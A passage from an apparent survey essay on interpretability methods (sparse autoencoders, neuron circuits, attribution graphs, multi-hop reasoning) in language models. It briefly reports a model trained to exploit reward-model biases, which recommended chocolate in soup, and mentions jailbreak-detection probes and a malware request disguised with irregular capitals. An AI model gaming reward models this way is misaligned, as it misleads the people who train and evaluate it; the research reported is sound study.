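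The table shows how the classifiers performed on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
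| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers could not choose neurons by inspection because almost none were interpretable, so they selected them using the balanced data. This gave the neurons an advantage, but the features still worked much better.

The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* objects that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT. A classifier trained on another model's word embeddings, with gender-related words deleted from the biased training data, reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data. Marks later agreed that this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems. He still thinks the method could help when a bias is known but no labelled data isolate it.

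The objection matters less for separability. The classifier mostly stopped using gender and became better at identifying professions, so the two influences could be separated. But if single words are enough to identify both, there may be little computation between the input and the answer. The experiment would then be weak evidence about whether longer chains of reasoning have separable steps.

### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

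The sparsity penalty can also produce features that do not match the ones a model uses. In feature splitting, an SAE divides one feature into several narrower ones. For example, a "plural noun" feature might become separate features for plural people, animals and objects, particularly in a large dictionary. A circuit would then have more parts even though the model had not changed.

In feature absorption, a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some inputs where the broader one should activate. Suppose a model represents "scissors" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "plural" and one for the object. If an SAE has a feature for each direction, both activate at 1 and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the "scissors" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same vector by itself with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty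 to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "plural" feature that doesn't activate on "scissors". Ablating that feature would disrupt verb agreement after "cats" but not after "scissors", and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for "scissors".

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, reports a limited test of whether dictionary size matters. On the same agreement tasks in Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features produced circuits of similar size. This is some evidence that the number of parts found in those decisions does not depend on dictionary size, though circuits of the same size could still divide the computation differently.

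SAEs also may not find the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on synthetic data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs for transformers with random weights often scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as SAEs for trained transformers. A readable feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. Ablation is a better test because it measures whether the feature affects the output. However, an SAE direction can affect the output without being one of the model's own units.

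### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving fundamental research on SAEs lower priority for the time being. They had tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The hardest test used kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data.

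An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used only one SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Linear probes trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse on the new jailbreaks. This suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, which would then be in the error term. An error node can therefore contain the information a decision depends on, even if the SAE leaves little variance unexplained.

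No small set of features worked as well as the probe, and Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept the model has, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. They are unsure whether a "true" set of concepts exists in models. They also cite other negative results, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which found that adding SAEs to simple baseline methods did not consistently improve classification. But they kept SAEs as a tool, partly because the features had helped them notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts.

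Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not give better sparse probes. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, not whether SAEs decompose a model's activations correctly. This seems right, and the probes also measured what information was present in one layer, not what caused the model to answer or refuse. DeepMind's results are a good reason to doubt that current SAEs provide a complete list of parts, but they are weak evidence about how many parts a decision has.

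### Measuring neurons in the right place

The evidence that features work better than neurons also depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of a vector inside the model, including coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that this definition made neuron circuits look far more diffuse than they are.

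An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B, the main model they studied, has 14,336 neurons. After each neuron applies its non-linear function, a matrix combines their activations into an output of 4,096 numbers. Suppose one neuron alone determined whether the verb was singular. Ablating that neuron would remove the signal, but the matrix spreads the neuron's contribution over all 4,096 output coordinates. If the spread were even, a circuit built from output coordinates would need about 2,000 of them to preserve half of the signal.

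The activations before this matrix are better candidates because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. This gives the individual coordinates a special status that the coordinates of the residual stream lack. When Arora and colleagues used these activations instead of the MLP outputs, the circuits for subject-verb agreement became about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

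The researchers closed the remaining gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's importance. Averaging gradients over several points can be inaccurate in deep models, so they used RelP, which calculates gradients in a simplified copy of the model.

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its attention weights, the scale of its residual stream, and the factor that each neuron's non-linear function applies.
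2. Hold these quantities fixed, so that most of the copy becomes linear.
3. Calculate the gradient of the margin in the copy, and multiply it by the change in each neuron's activation.

Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of signals, which would make the estimates too large. If the output is the product of 3 and 2, for example, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the true value of 6. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever two signals are multiplied. It needs one backward pass, while the older method used ten. The simplified copy is used only to select the neurons, and the tests of the finished circuit use the original model.

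With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 200 is about 0.04% of them. The true fraction is smaller, because a neuron used at two different words is counted twice. Neuron circuits were now about as small as SAE circuits at similar performance, and they do not need error nodes because they use the model's own activations. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, MLP activations were again competitive with SAEs.

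This undermines the argument that agreement looks diffuse in neurons and compact only in learned features. However, the earlier experiment used Pythia-70M, a much smaller model with a different kind of MLP. Arora and colleagues suggest that the newer MLP design, which multiplies two signals, may itself encourage sparsity. The profession classifier would also need another test, because the "neurons" that performed badly in that experiment included the same unsuitable coordinates.

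Even in a circuit with few neurons, a neuron may have more than one meaning. One neuron in an agreement circuit responds to plural nouns in several languages, but another activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural words in other languages. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

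### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Subject-verb agreement requires little more than carrying one piece of information to the verb, so Arora and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Amodei's example of a circuit answers this question by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in one of their own models using transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate MLP layers with sparse features.

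RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, written by another language model, and sorted these neurons into six groups. They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's new answer.

| Group | Example of what its neurons respond to | Did steering change the top answer? |
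|---|---|---|
| Capital | Washington, D.C. | yes |
| State | statehood | no |
| Dallas | places in Texas | yes |
| Texas | Texas | yes |
| Say a capital | phrases about state capitals | yes |
| Say Austin | words ending in "un" | yes |

With the "Texas" group suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. This is good evidence that identifying the state and naming its capital are separable. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

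The evidence that the steps happen in order is weaker. The experimenters measured only the final answer, so the "Dallas" neurons could have influenced it without going through the "Texas" neurons. A more direct test would be to suppress the "Dallas" neurons, check whether the "Texas" neurons became less active, and then see whether restoring only the "Texas" neurons brought back "Austin". The 23 neurons were also chosen from the 257 selected because their descriptions were readable. The other 234 might belong to the same groups or do something quite different. Steering also pushes neurons to values they may never reach normally, so it can show that a group can change an answer, but not how much the group contributed to the original one.

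### How much mean ablation can establish

The results are strong evidence that few neurons carry the information needed for subject-verb agreement. But mean ablation preserves whatever these very similar prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next, so the circuit only has to supply whether the subject is singular or plural. The tests of MLP neurons also appear to leave attention running normally, which means the count of 200 leaves out the attention heads that move this information between words.

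Arora and colleagues repeated some of the tests with zero ablation, which does not preserve the averages. MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits of the coordinates compared, so their advantage does not depend on mean ablation. Producing the verb from scratch could still take many more neurons than choosing its form.

A small set of neurons can also have many connections. Arora and colleagues studied the connections among the 1,000 most important neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges on each example. They needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, or roughly 100 per neuron. A chain in which each neuron depended on one or two earlier ones would need a few thousand at most. Many of the 100,000 edges could be redundant, or could connect neurons that do the same job and could be grouped into one step. Until someone groups the neurons and tests the connections between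 groups, 200 neurons with a strong combined effect could form either a short series of steps or a dense web.

These tests also cannot determine whether features or neurons are the real units. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of SAE features and a circuit of neurons can each reproduce the choice of verb. The two circuits may describe the same mechanism, since one feature's direction can combine the outputs of several neurons, but similar scores do not establish this. Researchers would have to check whether ablating the neurons switches off the corresponding features, and whether restoring those features reverses the effect on the choice of verb. The neurons in these agreement circuits were the ones with the largest average effects over 300 pairs of very similar sentences. Li and Subramani's more varied examples had only a small set of neurons in common, so a circuit that works on average may leave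 out many of the neurons that contribute to a particular answer.

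## Attribution graphs of single decisions

To find out what caused a particular answer, researchers can trace that answer alone instead of averaging over many prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which replaces a model's MLP layers with a more readable imitation and runs the result on a single prompt. This produces an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others and the output, and by how much. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

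### Imitating the MLP layers

Once we know where an attention head attends, its output depends linearly on its input, so contributions that travel through attention are easy to add up. MLP layers are harder because a feature before the layer may affect one after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linear function. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the layer as a whole. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activation it is given, a transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output, using a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at once.

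Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitated MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

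loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here, y(ℓ) is the true MLP output, dᵢ is the concatenation of all of feature i's output vectors, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty depends largely on how many features are active.

The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest transcoders averaged 88 active features per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku, with reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively.

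As a first test, the researchers replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's imitation and left attention running as usual. The most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. To exclude tokens that are too easy to predict, they had selected prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. The test is also demanding because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later one.

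### Drawing the graph for one prompt

To study a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues correct the imitation so that it matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors that rescale its residual stream.
2. Hold these quantities fixed in the replacement.
3. At every layer and position, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the imitation. These differences become error nodes.
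4. Draw a node for each active feature, each input token, each error and each likely output token.
5. Calculate how much every node contributes directly to every later one, and draw these contributions as edges.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
7. Group similar features, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

The corrected replacement gives the original answer however good or bad its features are, because the third step adds error nodes that supply whatever the features miss. Even a transcoder with no features would match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph explains the answer.

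The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. To find w, the researchers multiply the vector that s writes at each layer by a matrix J and by the vector that t reads, and add up the results for all the layers in between. J combines every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. These routes are linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of the edges into it. Suppose a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 has a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 2. If other nodes contribute 1 and the threshold is 2.5, "say Austin" activates at 3.

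These graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. To decide what to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. With these values in a matrix A, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers two-step paths, A³ three-step paths, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. But a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

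Influence in this sense differs from a share of the margin, because taking absolute values removes the distinction between support and opposition. If a node receives inputs of 3 and −2, they count as 60% and 40% of the influence on it, even though the second partly cancels the first.

### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens entirely through features. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens. Unlike the circuit score of the same name, this completeness score involves no ablation, and a higher value is better.

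Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature F and 20% from an error node, and F gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the share of the output's input that can be traced back to the prompt. The completeness score averages the non-error share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence, which gives (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67. Long chains get low replacement scores because the non-error shares multiply at each step. If features supply 80% of the input at each of three steps, only 51% of the influence can be traced back to the prompt.

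For one prompt about telephone interviews, the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes. The graph from ordinary transcoders, which have separate features for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

Ameisen and colleagues also pruned one graph to different sizes, counting the pruned nodes as errors. The prompt was an acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group".

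| Nodes kept | Completeness | Completeness gained per added node |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | 0.021 |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A small group of nodes accounts for more than half of the score, but the rest is spread over many nodes with small contributions, and there is no obvious cutoff. The decision falls somewhere between one with three causes and one with hundreds of equal causes. How short the explanation looks depends on the chosen threshold.

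### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attribution graph shows how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model infers the state and then its capital, and that it also uses a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

Grouping related features reveals two main routes to "Austin". "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups also raise the score of "Austin" directly. Other positive connections run straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing "Texas".

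After choosing and labeling the groups, the researchers inhibited each one in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activation of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

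They also replaced the middle step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the model's "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". The same method worked with places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activation.

These tests measured the intermediate groups as well as the final answer, unlike Arora and colleagues' neuron experiments on the same question. The two branches can change separately, which is good evidence that they are separable parts.

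However, part of the evidence for order follows almost automatically from the method. An intervention on a transcoder feature alters the MLP outputs over a range of layers and holds them at the altered values. Later features take these outputs as input, so the direct effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" may have to agree with the graph. The effects further along are the informative ones, especially the change in the answer. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point and treat effects on the model's output as the most important test.

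The swap to California is therefore the strongest evidence for an intermediate step. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so any direct route from Dallas to Austin was still available, yet the answer changed to match the new state. This shows that the state features can override the direct route. Like neuron steering, the swap doesn't measure how much each route contributed to the original answer. Measuring that would require removing each route separately, at its natural strength, and recording the loss in margin.

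### A chain or a web

The diagram of the Dallas example has only a handful of boxes and arrows. The graph behind it is much larger, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even the full interactive version is a simplification. They describe "massive complexity" as the most consistent finding of their investigations, and think a faithful description of the model's mechanisms may require an overwhelmingly large causal graph.

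Parallel paths are also normal. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path starts from the name and promotes basketball, while another starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. Ablating either path has a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three separate paths supply the initials of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", one from each word.

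None of this rules out causal chains, because several short chains can meet at an output, each with separable, ordered steps. But the answer then has several causes acting side by side, and describing only the most interesting path leaves out others that contributed. Many of the features outside that path are generic. In an addition problem, for example, some indicate only that the text is mathematical, and others raise the score of numbers in general. These features help explain why the model answered with a number, but not why it chose that particular number.

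Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values to change an answer, because setting them to zero was not enough. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the answer, and the effect became clear only at five times that strength. The researchers suggest that individual features often contribute only part of a mechanism, which is why they group them. They also suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism incompletely.

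A feature that contributes only weakly can still determine which answer a model gives. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias was towards recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and ordinary recipe features promoted it more. Yet steering the bias features negatively changed the answer to "vegetables". From the intervention alone, we might mistake the bias features for the main cause.

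Some decisions show a clear order in time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Steering these features changed the final word only when the researchers did so at the line break. A representation that appears several words in advance and affects what follows is hard to describe as one of many simultaneous influences. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

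### Whether the replacement works like the model

A replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original model by a different method. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent to which the two models use the same method "mechanistic faithfulness", and measure it by making the same change to both and checking whether they respond alike.

In one test, researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much this changed later features. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the feature pairs. This is fairly good, but both measures ignore sign, so the test could not detect cases where one feature raised another that the graph predicted it would lower. Some of the agreement may also come from the direct effects that the method nearly guarantees.

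In a broader test, the team disturbed the replacement and the original in the same way and compared the changes in later layers. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of roughly 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. The direction of the replacement's changes became gradually less accurate, and their size could become badly wrong, perhaps because the replacement holds its rescaling factors fixed.

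The method is therefore least reliable for claims about causal chains across many layers, which matter most here. A graph can predict a feature's next effect reasonably well, but a long chain depends on a series of such predictions. Larger dictionaries matched the original model's outputs more often, yet showed slight signs of being less faithful to its mechanism.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small Boolean model, whose true computation is known, in which a cross-layer transcoder can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that give the same answers. The usual sparsity penalties can encourage this replacement.

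The penalty in the loss function can favour a transcoder that skips a step in a causal chain. Suppose a model detects A, uses it to compute B in one layer, and uses B to compute C in a later layer. A faithful transcoder could have one feature that detects A and writes B, and another that reads B and writes C. If all the relevant lengths, activations and constants equal 1, the penalty is 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. But a single cross-layer feature could detect A and write both B and C. Its output vectors have a combined length of √2, so the penalty is tanh(√2) = 0.89. Training would favour the single feature, and the graph would show A causing C directly. The mistake would become visible only if someone removed B, which would eliminate C in the original model but not in the replacement.

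Ameisen and colleagues found a similar difference in practice. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter version is convenient if the seven steps only repeat the same information. But the ordinary transcoders' graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph could not show.

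The direct route from Dallas to Austin could partly be an artefact of this kind. But the Texas step appeared despite a penalty that can favour skipping steps, and the swap experiment supports it. If cross-layer transcoders tend to flatten computations, they make decisions look more like parallel influences and less like long chains.

The transcoder has few active features partly because of the sparsity penalty, so a graph with few parts does not by itself show that the model works with few parts. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew, which is another case of feature splitting.

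### Attention

A graph with fixed attention shows what information moved between words, but not why. For example, Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this word back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier one because it also followed "Aunt".

Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributes this answer to features active just after the letter B, but doesn't show how the model recognised the right date. Ameisen and colleagues investigated separately and found that some "correct answer" features played a crucial role, but they describe much of their explanation as conjecture. They say the limitation makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

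This omission would be serious for indirect object identification, the field's standard example of a causal chain. In the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention would show "Mary" moving to the end of the sentence, but it would miss most of the chain because the steps that ruled out "John" would largely disappear. Ameisen and colleagues' interventions also keep attention fixed, so they cannot reveal such effects either.

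Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to explain attention patterns. A head decides how strongly one position attends to another by multiplying information from both. If each position's information is a sum of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, with one from each position:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (feature i at the attending position) × (weight of the pair) × (feature j at the attended position)

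This identifies pairs such as "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features, so 235 active features at each position make 55,225 pairs for each head and pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues had also warned that several heads may share the work, so examining them one at a time would be misleading.

The extension addresses the method's most obvious gap, but researchers have not agreed on a solution. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write that researchers still lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. They propose breaking the space in which attention heads compare positions into a few readable components. Attention scores are high when features at the two positions align within these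 components. If this works widely, researchers might need to follow only a few components instead of tens of thousands of pairs. The original graphs leave open the separate question of whether attention decisions have few causes.

### Missing causes and human judgement

Error nodes send influence to later nodes but receive none, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one, which can hide the beginning of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues used irregular capitals to disguise a request for malware, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

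A standard graph also shows only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that other features have suppressed. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when it responds to a question, and features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Researchers need to know about the suppressed features to explain why the model answers at all. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing a question about Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, they would have had to pick them out from tens of millions of inactive features.

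People then decide which features to group into the boxes of the final diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. Their grouping can make a web of connections look like a chain. If 30 features related to Texas each influence 20 features that promote "Austin", grouping turns 600 connections into one arrow.

The grouping may still be correct. In the acronym example, three features for "Digital" respond to different uses of the word, but they all influence the same later features. Only the letter D matters for the acronym, so treating the three as one part loses little. We could test a proposed group by shifting activity among its members while keeping their total contribution the same. If the later features and the answer hardly change, the group acts as a unit.

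A greater concern is that Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how well the selected boxes in the simplified diagrams reproduce the answer by themselves, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting features. The groups in the Dallas diagram affect the answer in the expected ways, but we don't know how much of the answer they account for.

Automation could make the groups easier to reproduce. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the work of grouping and labelling features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the graphs to models that process images as well as text, but human experts still derived the final circuit. Researchers also choose how heavily to prune the graph. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features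 responsible for 80% of the effect on the output, as Ameisen and colleagues do, but 95% of the edge effect instead of 98%.

These problems limit how often the method succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The failures may come from attention, error nodes or suppressed features, or from decisions that are too distributed to summarise. The examples show that some decisions have identifiable steps, but until researchers can separate these explanations, we cannot use the success rate to estimate how common such decisions are.

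### Replications and a larger comparison

Other groups have reproduced the basic approach. In a joint account of work at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the graphs usually look sensible but have some missing or uninterpretable parts. Gemma 2 2B, which is much smaller than commercial models, also activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features on a version of the Dallas question. It had direct paths from Dallas to Austin as well.

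This makes it less likely that both routes are specific to Haiku. The first public software for these graphs used ordinary transcoders for Gemma. If the Dallas graph came from that version, its shortcut cannot come from one feature writing to several layers. But the replications use the same general method, including fixed attention and sparse features, so they could share its errors. Arora and colleagues' neuron groups for the Dallas question provide more independent support, because identifying neurons doesn't require a transcoder.

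Not every replication produced a simple explanation. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, while others promoted them regardless of the input. One feature promoted even numbers after an odd input, which does not help with this task. The graph differed somewhat from an earlier explanation of the same behaviour. Parts of the graph were readable, but the answer came from several imperfect rules that together favoured larger numbers.

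Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also warn that transcoders can break up geometric structures. For example, a graph shows lookup tables for addition where other researchers have found a helix. The team compares a graph to an execution trace, which records what a program did on one input but not its general rule. A trace may be enough to explain one decision, but one underlying method could still produce many graphs with different features.

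Most of these studies examine a few prompts closely, but Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared large numbers of graphs in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The researchers built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on each of three sets of questions that require facts from several passages.

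The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections than those for incorrect answers, which were more fragmented and depended more on a few nodes. The pattern also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. A classifier trained on the graphs predicted whether an answer was correct more accurately than the model's own judgement did, by an average of 11.53%.

Guo and colleagues added up the influence of all the features at each word, so the nodes in their graphs are tokens, and "distributed" means that the influence was spread over more words of the question, documents and answer. This does not necessarily show that good decisions come from distributed computation, because a correct answer to a question that combines several passages should draw on more than one place. They also found greater depth, so these answers may involve both more sources and more steps. The two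 findings are not fully independent, because adding connections to a graph can also create longer paths.

The graphs again hold attention fixed, but Guo and colleagues tested their interpretation of the graphs by changing attention. They increased attention among the words of the question in early layers, reduced early attention to the retrieved text, and strengthened the connection between the question and the generated answer in later layers. On 667 questions with both relevant and distracting passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, about 34 more correct answers. This result supports the idea that weak use of the question contributes to errors. The experiment did not test individual edges of the graphs, and the same changes could have helped whether the model combined evidence through a few separable steps or through many small interactions.

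## Whether two-step questions and arithmetic are solved in ordered steps

Researchers using an attribution graph have to discover a model's steps before they can test them. This is easier for tasks where they know in advance which intermediate results an ordered solution needs. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" step by step, a model has to identify John Lennon before Yoko Ono. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 step by step, it has to compute 21 and then 42. Researchers can look for these results inside the model and check whether changing them changes the answer.

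A model could also name Ono as the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" without working in ordered steps. In an ordered chain, replacing Lennon with another singer at the intermediate step should change the answer to that singer's spouse. In parallel paths that merge, each path settles part of the answer and a last step combines the parts, so damage to one path should spoil only its part. In a sum of votes, many contributions each raise the scores of some answers directly, and their order doesn't matter. "Imagine" might raise the scores of people connected with the song, and "spouse" might raise the scores of people known for whom they married, which could be enough to pick out Ono without the model ever representing Lennon.

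### Finding the unspoken name

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for both steps in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The unstated link, here Stevie Wonder, is called the bridge entity.

To measure how strongly a model recalled the bridge, the researchers took the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into word probabilities as if it had reached the last layer. The recall score is the log probability of the first token of the bridge's name. They then checked whether the score was higher than in prompts that mentioned another song, such as "Thriller", or another relation, such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second comparison matters because the song's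 title alone might raise its singer's score. Chance is 50% in both comparisons. In the best layer, the correct description scored higher than the one with another song in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. It scored higher than the one with another relation in 63% and 76% of cases.

For the second step, they nudged the activation x in the direction that raises the recall score R fastest:

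x̂ = x + α∇R(x)

If the model uses the bridge, this should move its predictions towards those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved that way in 64% of cases in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest. Both tests succeeded in at most 46% of cases in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. Two independent tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones.

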